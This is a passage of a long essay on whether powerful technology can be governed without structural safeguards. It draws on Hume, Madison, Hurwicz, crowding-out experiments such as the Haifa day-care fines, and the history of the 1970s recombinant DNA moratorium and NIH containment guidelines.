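# Whether powerful technology can be governed without structural safeguards

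## The argument that intentions, laws, memory and inventions are not enough

A structural safeguard is an arrangement of powers, procedures or physical design that limits harm even when those in charge err, forget, are replaced or act in bad faith. A boiler's relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, whether or not the operator is looking at the gauge. A court with the power to void an unlawful order is another example. The claim that dangerous technology needs such safeguards belongs to political and applied ethics. People who control something dangerous usually offer other assurances: that they mean well, that the law forbids misuse, that everybody remembers the last disaster, or that engineers have invented something that solves the problem. Proponents of structural safeguards agree that all four help but argue that none is enough alone.

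The reasoning is much older than the technology. Writers on constitutions first applied it to the dangers of government. Economists returned to it in the twentieth century and gave it a mathematical form. It also applies to a reactor or a laboratory that handles pathogens, because there too a few people hold a power that can hurt many others.

### When a law or a device becomes a safeguard

A statute that forbids a laboratory to release a pathogen becomes a structural safeguard only when an independent body has the information to detect a breach and the power to act on it. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing rules for self-interested people, set a slightly higher standard in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He counted an institution as genuinely implemented only if it had the money and information to run, and legislation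 authorising it.

He described the difference between what the law says and what people do as a difference between two games. The law defines the legal game, with its permitted moves and their consequences. People actually play the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rule is a worse choice in the true game than keeping it. So a set of rules can look stable on paper, because nobody gains by switching from one legal move to another, and still fail because an illegal move brings a greater gain and nobody punishes it.

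A device becomes a structural safeguard when those it restrains cannot switch it off. Hurwicz's example is a row of spikes in a parking lot that slashes the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. The spikes work without a guard, and drivers cannot retract them. The lot's owner can, so the spikes are a structural safeguard only against drivers. The same question of whom a device restrains applies to any lock or limiter.

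### Where the argument comes from

The usual starting point is David Hume's 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*. Hume reported a maxim of political writers that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who acts only from private interest. The designer should arrange the offices of state so that even a knave serves the public when he pursues his own interest. Otherwise citizens have only their rulers' goodwill to protect them, which Hume counted as no security. This approach, now called worst-case design, assumes that those who hold power in an institution might be self-interested, whether or not most of them are.

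Hume then remarked that it seemed strange for a maxim to be true in politics and "false in fact", since he knew that most people are not knaves. He explained that honour restrains people well when they act alone but badly when they act as a party. A party member can count on his own side's approval for whatever serves it, and he soon learns to despise what opponents say. Because an assembly decides by majority, if self-interest sways the majority, the whole body behaves as if it had no public-spirited members.

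*Are Two Knaves Better than One?* (Farrant and Paganelli, 2005) makes the same point in terms of reputation. Someone who cheats a trading partner bears all the damage to his reputation, but in a party of *n* members he bears roughly one *n*th of it, because the damage falls mainly on the party's name. To use invented numbers, suppose a dishonest vote gains a member 5 and does 100 in damage to reputation. He would refrain if he stood alone, but in a party of fifty his share of the damage is only 2, so he gains by voting dishonestly. The economist Erik Matson, in The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?*, thinks this is the most compelling defence of the maxim. He adds that people in such a group often harm outsiders while sincerely believing, with their colleagues' encouragement, that they are serving the common good. The argument for worst-case design therefore does not depend on a low opinion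 of anyone's private character, which makes it harder to answer by pointing out how decent the people in charge are.

In America, Alexander Hamilton took the maxim directly from Hume, as the National Constitution Center notes. James Madison applied it in detail to institutions in the essays he wrote in 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the new federal constitution. In *The Federalist 48* he argued that precise written limits on each branch of government were not enough, using Virginia as his example. Virginia's constitution declared that the legislative, executive and judicial powers must stay separate. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature nonetheless decided cases that belonged to the courts and habitually directed the executive. He explained that it could do so because judges and executive officers depended on it for their pay, and some for their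 posts, and because it could pass any encroachment as an act that bound them.

*The Federalist 51*, published five days later, proposed the remedy. Hamilton also claimed to have written it, though internal evidence points to Madison. Each office must have both the constitutional means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so, because "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition". If judges depend on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else is "merely nominal". Madison did not think that granting powers of resistance was enough. He doubted that an absolute veto would be safe with a chief executive, who might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

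Two centuries later, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan asked why anyone should design for knaves if knaves are rare. Their answer, in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of *The Reason of Rules* (1985), begins with a person who hires a builder and pays a large sum in advance. The client checks the builder's reputation and hires only someone who seems honest, but then has a lawyer draw up the contract as if the builder were a rogue. This is consistent, because the contract exists to cover the case in which the builder is dishonest.

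A second step in the argument is that planning for the average person can underestimate the danger. Suppose a monopolist who fully exploits his position does harm of 100. With a straight-line demand curve, the harm grows with the square of the gap between his output and the competitive level, so a monopolist who restricts output half as much does a quarter of the harm, 25. Now suppose half of all monopolists exploit their position fully and the other half, out of public spirit, charge the competitive price. The average monopolist restricts output halfway, so an analyst who plans for the average expects harm of 25. The true average is 50, twice that estimate, because the full exploiters add more harm than the public-spirited monopolists remove.

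The same numbers also limit the conclusion. An imaginary monopolist who did harm of exactly 50 would go about 71 percent of the way to full exploitation, which makes him worse than average but still better than Hume's knave. The argument also depends on harm rising faster than misconduct. If harm rises in proportion to misconduct, planning for the average is fine. Brennan and Buchanan say that how much the exercise matters depends on how common self-interest is, and that restrictive rules have drawbacks. For example, a constitutional ban on budget deficits would constrain a far-sighted government as well as a reckless one.

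### Why each of the four fails alone

Good intentions belong to particular people, who eventually leave their positions. Hume, in *That Politics May Be Reduced to a Science*, was sorry to think that human affairs might have no more stability than the character of the current governors gives them. Their successors may also have worse intentions. Brennan and Buchanan compare high office to a monopoly put up for auction, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who intends to exploit it most. They also describe a game in which each of two players gains by cheating, and gains far more by it if the other cheats too. A player who values the other's dollar at ten cents will play fair only if she expects about nine in ten of the people she meets to do the same. Her good intentions can lead her to play fair, but a modest amount of doubt about the others is enough to make her cheat.

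Laws fail on their own when they are what Madison called parchment barriers, written limits on power with nothing to enforce them. One of his examples was Pennsylvania, whose constitution provided for a council of censors to inquire whether the branches of government had kept within their powers. The council met in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public to read, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had varied judges' salaries, which the constitution required to be fixed. Both sides in the council accepted most of these facts. But the council's job was to inquire, and it did so after the laws had passed. Madison thought the war with Britain explained some of the violations, but not most of them.

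These writers say less about memory, so the case against relying on it has to be pieced together. People who lived through an accident retire, and their successors have at best read about it. Madison also thought the people who wrote the first state constitutions remembered the king so well that they constantly guarded against an overmighty executive and never considered that a legislature might gather all the power instead. Vividly remembering one disaster helps people prevent a repeat, but it can make them careless about a different one. Elsewhere Madison wrote that experience had taught mankind the need for "auxiliary precautions" in addition to government's dependence on the people. This is probably the best use of memory, as a reason for one generation to build a safeguard that can remain after the memory fades.

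The last of the four is the technological fix, a device or technique used to avoid a harder change in conduct, training or institutions. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the phrase in 1965, according to Johnston (2018) in *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*, and he meant it as praise. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that persuading millions of people to behave differently is slow and usually disappointing, whereas an invention can make that unnecessary. His examples included the intrauterine device, which requires one decision where the contraceptive pill requires one every day, and safer cars, which protect drunk drivers whom campaigns have failed to reform. His boldest example was the hydrogen bomb, which he thought had done more for peace than religious leaders had, because it left governments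 no rational alternative. He later recalled, in a passage reprinted by IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), that he had seen nuclear energy as the ultimate fix, one that would end quarrels over raw materials. Yet the 1966 article also contains most of the case against his position. He wrote that such fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" (stable only until something disturbs them) and to replace one social problem with another, and that putting one into effect itself requires a social decision. He conceded that technology would never replace social engineering, and claimed in the end that it makes hard problems less hard and gives people more time to solve them.

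Weinberg's examples differ, however, in whether they pass the test for a structural safeguard. A safer car passes, at least as far as drivers are concerned, because a drunk driver cannot weaken its bodywork. The hydrogen bomb fails because it restrains leaders only by frightening them, and they keep control of the weapon. Weinberg saw this difficulty, since he thought the main danger of nuclear war came from irresponsible leaders, but his answer was civil defence, another technological fix. The objection to technological fixes therefore applies only where a device still needs good conduct from the people it was supposed to make safe, and where installing it becomes the reason for leaving training or institutions as they were.

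### What a safeguard is worth

None of this shows that a given safeguard is worth its cost, but a simple calculation can help. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that someone will abuse a power, and that the abuse would cause a loss of 10,000 (in money or any other unit). The expected loss is 1 percent of 10,000, or 100. A safeguard that costs 20 and prevents 90 percent of the expected loss reduces it to 10, for a total of 30 including the safeguard. That is less than the original 100, even though there is a 99 percent chance that nobody would have abused the power and the safeguard would have prevented nothing.

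If the abuse would cause a loss of only 100, the expected loss without a safeguard is 1. With the safeguard, the expected loss is 0.1, but adding the safeguard's price of 20 brings the total to 20.1. The safeguard is no longer worth its price, even though the chance of abuse and people's honesty have not changed.

A safeguard is worth its cost when *p* × *e* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of abuse, *e* the share of the loss that the safeguard prevents, *L* the size of the loss and *c* the cost. With the other numbers as above, the safeguard breaks even when the loss is about 2,222. If the loss stays at 10,000, the safeguard is still worth its cost when abuse is half or even a quarter as likely as first thought, and stops being so only when the chance falls to about 0.22 percent. This is why "almost everyone in this field is responsible" is a weak reply when the possible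 loss is very large. It can be true while the safeguard is still worth its cost. Technology affects the argument mainly by increasing *L*. People are presumably about as honest as they were in Hume's day, but one person can now do far more damage.

Madison wrote that the provision for defence must be in proportion to the danger of attack. Farrant and Paganelli describe what happens when the designer of the rules misjudges people. Rules built for knaves are either unnecessary or, if they bind, somewhat inefficient when applied to angels, while rules built for angels lead to large losses when applied to knaves. This asymmetry favours caution, but only while *c* stays small. *c* is easy to underestimate because it should include delays, good actions that the rule blocks, and any crowding out, which happens when fines, monitoring or controls weaken a person's own motive to act well.

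### Safeguards that fail together

In theory, several safeguards are much more reliable than one. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, and their failures are independent, the chance that all four fail at once is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose instead that a shared cause, such as a power cut, a budget crisis or an order from a superior to whom all four inspectors report, disables all four safeguards one time in twenty. Each safeguard could still fail one time in ten, with half of its failures now coming from the shared cause, so testing the four one at a time would reveal no difference. But the chance that all of them fail together would now be about one in twenty, some 500 times higher than if they failed independently. A fifth safeguard exposed to the same cause would barely change that chance, whereas halving the frequency of the shared cause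 would nearly halve it.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event or pressure defeats several safeguards at once. It is a practical concern in nuclear plants, which have duplicate pumps and generators for safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that when it assesses a plant's lapses in performance, a raised potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk. Virginia's constitution had the same flaw. It separated the powers of government on paper, but one legislature paid them all. The number of safeguards is therefore poor evidence of safety until it is clear who funds, appoints and commands each one.

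### Harm and domination

The argument so far has been that structural safeguards are worth having because they reduce expected harm. The philosopher Philip Pettit has a different reason for wanting to check the powerful. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, even when that power is used kindly.

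Pettit develops the definition from Isaiah Berlin's comparison of a free choice to a set of open doors. In Berlin's account, a person is free if all the doors are open, including those she does not want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could shut any door whenever he liked but so far has not. Nobody has interfered with her, but she goes through the door only because the doorkeeper lets her, so Pettit concludes that the doorkeeper controls her choice without doing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the harsher, traditional example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone but keeps the right to whip them when he pleases. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, those slaves would have a good measure of it, which some people find deeply counterintuitive.

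The two arguments lead to different conclusions when the chance of abuse is zero. Under the formula, a safeguard costing 20 would then prevent nothing, so nobody should buy it. Pettit's complaint still applies, since the master's power is just as unchecked when he is certain never to use it. The reverse happens with a thicker containment wall around a reactor, which reduces expected harm but leaves the operator's power over the neighbours unchanged.

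The record of real technologies can test only the argument from reliability. If scientists or officials restrained themselves for decades and nobody came to harm, that counts against this argument but not against Pettit's, because he never predicted that harm would follow. A defender of structural safeguards who switches to Pettit's argument whenever a case goes badly has not answered the evidence against the first.

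### Who guards the guardians?

Every safeguard that involves people seems to need another one behind it. If inspectors watch a laboratory because its staff might act in bad faith, the inspectors might too, and so might whoever watches them. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guardians. This problem threatens the whole argument for safeguards, because a safeguard that works only if somebody at the top is trustworthy still relies on good intentions. Farrant and Paganelli make a version of this criticism of Buchanan. He wants constitutional rules to restrain self-interested politicians, but in their view he tacitly assumes that angels will write and enforce those rules.

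Hurwicz took Juvenal's question as the title of his lecture and answered that the chain of guards need not be infinite because it can form a loop. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so three guards are enough and none is at the top. Elections can create a similar loop, in which officials police citizens, supervisors police officials, and citizens can vote supervisors out. He also described an agency in which staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share further up, until senior unelected judicial officials organised a sting. These officials seem to have acted because the arrests helped their careers and protected them from blame, so ending the corruption did not require anyone to be especially virtuous.

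Hurwicz stated that the circle works only if watching actually makes the guards behave honestly. Three guards who agree to split the treasure fit the rest of the description but fail this condition. Collusion is a common-cause failure in the sense used above, and a circle of guards is only as good as the obstacles to collusion. Hume thought self-interest supplied some of these obstacles. He was puzzled that the House of Commons had not taken over the whole British constitution, which it could have done by withholding money from the Crown. He reasoned that the Crown had offices to give away and individual members wanted them, so enough members would always side with the Crown to prevent a takeover. Hume admitted that others would call this corruption, but the mechanism does not depend on virtuous people, and Farrant and Paganelli think it makes Hume more consistent than Buchanan.

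Hurwicz recognised limits to his reply. He believed that some people, whom he called intervenors, enforce rules honestly because of their own ethics, and that well-functioning societies try to pick judges and rulers from among them. He also thought that some rules cannot be implemented in some societies at all, and cited Prohibition, which in his judgement the United States never effectively enforced. He established that the regress can stop, which is enough to answer Juvenal, but not that any particular arrangement does stop it. Whether one does depends on who has a reason to defect from a collusive bargain and whether anyone would find out.

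Hurwicz chose his illustrations and Madison chose his two states, and the choice of cases can decide an argument like this in advance. Almost any disaster, examined afterwards, turns out to have lacked some safeguard that would have prevented it, so studying only disasters doesn't show how often people managed without one. A fair test also needs cases in which intentions or written rules worked, and cases in which harm occurred despite safeguards. The seven cases that follow therefore include successes, such as biologists' restraint of their own research on recombinant DNA and the treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals.

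## Experiments on whether controls weaken good conduct

The earlier calculation assumed a 1 percent chance of abuse with or without a safeguard. Critics of worst-case design doubt this. They argue that people notice when rules treat them as knaves, and that some then start to behave like knaves. If so, a safeguard can cause some of the abuse it is supposed to stop. This effect, called crowding out, is the strongest objection to Hume's maxim because it applies even where everyone agrees that abuse would be terrible and safeguards are cheap.

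### Frey and Bowles

The economist Bruno Frey gave the objection its best-known form in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), which argued that laws expressing distrust risk destroying the goodwill that citizens and politicians have towards the state. He thought a workable constitution still has to be strict enough to deter exploitation, but must also convey trust.

In *Trusting Constitutions*, Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) describe two ways that controls could weaken good conduct. People who feel that an outside rule controls them have less need of their own reason to act well, so they let that reason lapse. People also lose motivation when a rule implies that nobody has noticed their good motives or competence, as someone who cooked for a friend would if the friend offered to pay. But rules that people see as supportive can strengthen their motives, which Frey and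 colleagues call crowding in. They expect the most harm where those affected had no say in the rule and where the person imposing it deals closely with the person subject to it. They also think the harm can spread to areas that the rule does not cover.

Their main evidence comes from Swiss taxes. They classed about a third of the 26 cantons as direct democracies, where citizens can propose laws and vote on them, and another third as purely representative. They then compared how much income taxpayers hid in 1965, 1970 and 1978, allowing for tax rates, audits, penalties, income and age. In the direct democracies, the hidden share was 7.7 percentage points below the average for all cantons, or about 1,600 francs less per taxpayer. In the representative cantons, it was 4 points above the average. Neither the frequency of audits nor the size of penalties had a statistically significant effect.

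This is a correlation, and cantons whose people already trusted the state may have been more willing to give voters power. It also measures the effect of letting people take part, which is not quite the effect of distrusting them. Frey's remedy fits poorly with the case against structural safeguards, because a referendum is itself a safeguard against people in power. It lets citizens overrule legislators whether or not the legislators mean well. The tax figures also concern the conduct of ordinary citizens rather than that of the people who govern them, who are the subject of Hume's maxim.

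Samuel Bowles, another economist, made a wider claim in a 2008 review of behavioural experiments. He argued that any policy that appeals to self-interest, including a reward, may signal that selfishness is appropriate in the situation, make people more selfish over time, make them feel less in charge of their own conduct, or convey distrust. According to *The Moral Economy*, a Boston Review article on Bowles's later book of that name, people have several sets of preferences and take cues about which to apply. A fine or a bonus can be such a cue. If Bowles is right that people also learn selfishness from incentives, withdrawing a bad incentive may not undo the damage.

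### Late parents in Haifa

The most famous evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at four in the afternoon. When a parent came late, a teacher had to wait with the child. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private centres for 20 weeks in 1998. For the first four weeks they only counted late pickups. They then had six centres, chosen at random, charge 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more, while the other four, the control group, charged nothing. After twelve weeks the six centres dropped the fine.

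Lateness rose under the fine, although deterrence theory predicts that it should have fallen. The six centres averaged 8 late pickups each per week before the fine, about 12 in its first four weeks, and then between 18 and 19. The average stayed at about 19 after the fine ended. In the control group, it remained between 8 and 10 throughout.

The fine for picking up a child late was 10 shekels, or about $2.70, against a monthly fee of some $380. A parking fine in Israel was 75 shekels, and a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was roughly the going rate for the extra childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini's best-known explanation is that parents came to see the fine as a price. Parents had felt they should not take advantage of a teacher's kindness, but once they were buying a service, they could buy as much as they liked. Gneezy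 and Rustichini had to add another social norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," to explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered a rival explanation in which parents are entirely selfish throughout. The contract with the centre did not mention lateness, so parents could not know how the owner might react. Some owners might expel a child, while others would only complain or charge a little. While parents were unsure which type they faced, they kept their delays modest. Parents inferred from the small fine that the owner was the mild type and that nothing worse was coming. After testing this for a few weeks and finding it true, they came later. They did not forget what they had learned when the fine was cancelled, which explains without a further assumption why lateness stayed high in the last four weeks. Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that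 their data could not refute either explanation.

The choice between the explanations matters for worst-case design. If the fine replaced a moral duty with a price, the study supports Frey. If it instead revealed that the owner had no serious sanction, the parents had no virtue to crowd out and the penalty was too weak to deter anyone, which would favour stronger safeguards. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

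*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a short preliminary report, describes a repeat with ten more centres over 18 weeks. Six of them again introduced a fine of 10 shekels. Lateness rose, and was higher still after the fine ended. This time the researchers had records for each family, and the increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. That is a little surprising if fines mainly worsen the conduct of conscientious parents. It fits the idea that habitual latecomers were testing the limits, though they may simply have had the most use for extra time. The repeat makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but it came from the same researchers and did not settle why the effect occurs.

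### A minimum contribution in the laboratory

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied control by one person over another. They paired players anonymously. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could transfer any number of them to the other, the principal. The principal received two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the transfer, the principal could either leave the agent free or require at least 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. Agents stated what they would give in each case before learning the principal's choice, so Falk and Kosfeld could compare each agent's two answers.

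Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so if everyone were selfish, principals should always impose a minimum. The gap shrank as the minimum rose. With a minimum of 5, the average transfer was 12.2 points under control and 25.1 without it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. With a minimum of 20, they were 25.4 and 26.7, because the minimum alone secured most of what agents would have given freely. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the principal's choice as a sign of distrust and a limit on their autonomy.

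Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, imposed the minimum of 10. Agents in this version gave more than agents whose principal had chosen to control them. They seem to have minded mostly the principal's decision to restrict them, rather than the restriction itself.

The averages also leave out the worst outcomes, which worst-case design is meant to prevent. Without a minimum, a principal might receive nothing. A principal who could not survive a transfer below 10 points should impose the minimum, even though it lowers the average transfer by 5.5 points. The neighbours of a reactor are in this position. A principal who wants the highest average and can tolerate an occasional zero should leave the agent free, and a factory owner who wants enthusiastic staff is often in that position.

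### Later evidence

Other researchers have confirmed that control can have hidden costs, but they disagree about whether these are large. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of Falk and Kosfeld's experiment and classes the outcome as mixed. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but found that these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

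The effect has been harder to find outside the laboratory. In *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, Landry, Lange and colleagues used data from nearly 3,000 households and found little support for hidden costs of conditional rewards and punishments. Students in a laboratory may attend closely to what a stranger's choice implies about them because the game contains little else, whereas people in an ordinary job know many things about their employer besides a rule.

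A survey by Frey and Reto Jegen had reached a more favourable verdict a decade earlier. They called the evidence for both crowding out and crowding in compelling, but claimed only that the effect can outweigh the ordinary effect of an incentive "in specific cases". More recently, *Financial Incentives and Performance*, by Cala, Havranek and colleagues, collected 1,568 estimates from economics of how payment affects performance. It corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results. In field experiments, the corrected effects were zero or tiny. Payment did not generally make people perform worse, as a strong version of crowding out would predict, but it did not help much either. The analysis covers payments, not locks or inspections, so it offers little evidence about most structural safeguards.

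The strength of a control may explain some of the disagreement. Bohnet, Frey and a co-author modelled contracts under different chances of enforcement and tested the model in the laboratory. People kept their contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. A moderate chance of enforcement weakened trustworthiness but was too low to make up for the loss. The small fine in Haifa and the low minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's game both look like similar half-measures. The designs differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives reason to doubt that a mild control is always a safe compromise between trusting people and restraining them.

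### Pettit's alternative

Philip Pettit accepts much of the objection, although his theory of non-domination gives him a separate reason to check the powerful. In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* he proposes designing institutions first for people who comply and only then for those who do not. He thinks most people in office usually decide by asking what their role requires, and that self-interest takes over mainly when something threatens it. Rules designed as if everyone were a knave may lead people to think about their own interests all the time.

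Pettit's designer therefore starts with screens, which affect who gets a position and which options they have in it. The designer then adds sanctions that support honest people's motives, such as the approval or disapproval of colleagues, and reserves severe penalties for people on whom gentler measures have not worked.

This order suits tax offices well, because a taxpayer who cheats once does limited damage and the office can treat him more strictly the next year. It suits a laboratory holding a dangerous pathogen less well, because the first serious offence may be the disaster. Such a laboratory has to rely mainly on Pettit's screens, particularly those that remove an option altogether. A freezer that no single person can open is both a screen in his sense and a structural safeguard. His proposal therefore conflicts with worst-case design less than it first appears to. He objects to making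 the threat of punishment the main way of dealing with people who have done nothing wrong.

### How much crowding out a safeguard can survive

The expected-loss example can include crowding out. In that example, a safeguard that cost 20 and prevented 90 percent of the loss cut the expected cost from 100 to 30. If staff resent the safeguard and the chance of abuse doubles from 1 to 2 percent, the expected loss before prevention is 200, of which 20 remains after prevention. Adding the safeguard's price of 20 gives a total of 40, still well below the expected cost of 100 without it.

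Suppose instead that a control triples the chance of abuse to 3 percent and prevents only 40 percent of the loss. The expected loss is 300 before prevention and 180 after it. Adding the control's price of 20 brings the total to 200, double the expected cost of 100 with no control. Without crowding out, the total would have been 60 plus 20, or 80, and the control would have been worth having.

In general, let *k* be the number by which the safeguard multiplies the chance of abuse. With *p*, *e*, *L* and *c* as before, the safeguard is worth having when

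*k* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *e*) + *c* < *p* × *L*.

At a price of 20, the safeguard that prevents 90 percent of the loss remains worthwhile until abuse becomes eight times as likely, while the one that prevents 40 percent stops being worthwhile once abuse becomes a third more likely. Crowding out therefore mainly threatens controls that leave much of the harm possible. None of the experiments gives a value of *k* for a reactor or a weapon. Late pickups in Haifa slightly more than doubled, but lateness is a mild offence, and under the selfish explanation the increase was not crowding out.

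### Which safeguards the objection reaches

The evidence is clearest against small fines and against controls that one person visibly chooses to impose on another. A fine works only by changing what people want to do, so it can undermine good conduct if it weakens their other reasons for behaving well. The laboratory results also suggest that monitoring one individual without giving a reason is likely to provoke resentment. Both conclusions come from low-stakes settings, and the field research on households found little effect, so the size of these effects should be treated with caution.

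The objection mostly doesn't apply to physical design. A valve or a lock with two keys limits what people can do, however they feel about it. A resentful operator might look for ways around it, but the example above shows that a device that stops nearly all the harm can tolerate a large increase in attempts. This conclusion rests on how such devices work and on the arithmetic, because none of these experiments tested a valve or a lock.

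Routine checks that apply to everyone, including senior staff, probably avoid most of this effect too, because a measure like a bag search at every exit doesn't single anyone out as a suspect. Falk and Kosfeld's experiment gives this some support, since agents gave more when the experimenters set the minimum than when their own principal did. Applying that result from an anonymous game to a workplace is still an inference, and so is expecting staff to see a universal check as fair. Frey and colleagues' account implies that this may depend on whether staff had a say in the check.

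The objection has some force even when locks are good and checks apply to everyone, because, as Frey points out, lost motivation can spread. Dangerous work relies on people doing things that no device can compel, such as reporting their own mistakes or mentioning a worry to a superior. If heavy controls made staff less willing to do these things, they could increase a plant's risk of error even while reducing its risk of sabotage.

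## Recombinant DNA: scientists who restrained themselves

Recombinant DNA joins pieces of DNA from different sources, often from different species. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972. A bacterium given a human gene copies the gene whenever it divides, and may also make the protein the gene encodes, such as insulin. In 1974 leading researchers in the field asked all their colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, although nobody had been hurt and no law required a pause. This is the best case for trusting good intentions, because the researchers who asked for the pause were delaying their own work.

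### The letter and the conference

Researchers warned of the risks at a conference in 1973, and the National Academy of Sciences responded by forming a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Its eleven members published their advice in July 1974 in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), now usually called the Berg letter. They were worried about *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium laboratories used to copy the new DNA. Some strains live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease, so DNA from a laboratory might spread among people, animals or plants.

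The committee asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria a toxin or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into a form that could multiply in bacteria. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. It admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

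Some scientists thought this kind of caution was excessive. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier meeting on animal viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, so researchers ought to accept some risk. Many scientists also protested against the Berg letter, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. The moratorium had no inspectors, so this claim rests on the lack of any known breach.

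The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with about 150 participants from 15 countries. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, reported that most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers, with standards that were strict at first and changed as knowledge improved. They said a few experiments should still wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The statement was not binding, so until national bodies wrote codes of practice, they could only urge individual scientists to use it as a guide.

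### Matching containment to risk

The new NIH advisory committee met for the first time the day after the conference ended, and the NIH announced its guidelines in June 1976. They kept the main principle of Asilomar, that stronger containment should accompany greater estimated risk. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a history that he wrote as an NIH official in 1983, describes four levels of physical containment:

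| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practices of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that staff reach into through glove ports, with further barriers around them |

Biological containment was a newer idea, and Berg and colleagues considered it the most significant way to limit the spread of recombinant DNA. Researchers would use bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, for example because they needed nutrients that are scarce in nature or because sunlight killed them. The guidelines defined three levels. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not usually establish itself in a healthy gut. EK2 meant a weaker strain, in which the inserted DNA survived outside special laboratory conditions in no more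 than about one in 100 million cases. EK3 required animal tests to confirm this.

In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, Singer (1977) assumed that a typical laboratory accident involved a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. If a thousand EK2 bacteria escaped and the limit held in real conditions, the inserted DNA would survive in about one such accident in 100,000.

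Each experiment needed both kinds of containment. Work with mixed fragments of bird DNA, for instance, required P3 and EK2. The rules for the same work with primate DNA were stricter, requiring either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3, because a primate virus hidden in the sample might infect people. No one had submitted an EK3 system for approval by January 1977, so the primate work could be done only in the few P4 laboratories.

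Singer explains that each kind of containment backed up the other. This worked because the two had little in common. A torn glove or a broken fan could let bacteria out of the room, but it would not help them find the missing nutrients. The weakened bacteria were therefore a structural safeguard against careless staff, who could not make them hardier by forgetting a procedure. The bacteria did not protect against a scientist who deliberately used a different strain.

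### How the promise became a rule

The NIH's main power over scientists was its funding. Anyone who applied for a grant to work with recombinant DNA had to estimate the hazard, state which containment they would use and certify that the necessary facilities and training existed. The experts who judged the application also judged that estimate. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee to examine its equipment and facilities. The NIH director had to certify every EK2 and EK3 system after the advisory committee had seen the test data, so researchers could not declare a strain safe on their own.

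These arrangements still depended heavily on the people they restrained. Singer notes that primary responsibility for following the guidelines stayed with the scientist in charge of the experiment. The biohazard committees belonged to institutions that wanted the grants, and the NIH policed research that it also funded. The advisory committee began with 14 members, all of them scientists, and added two laymen in 1976 at its own suggestion. In 1978 the NIH enlarged it to 25 members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, ethics or public health. Every local committee then had to include at least two people from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community.

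The rules were more than a voluntary commitment, because a laboratory that broke them risked losing its funding. But that threat could not deter a company that never applied for grants.

### What stayed outside

In 1977 a federal committee recommended a law to extend the guidelines to private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, and more than 100 witnesses testified. The sponsors disagreed about many provisions, and none of the bills reached the floor of the House or Senate. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, had come to regret supporting the moratorium and campaigned against any legislation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

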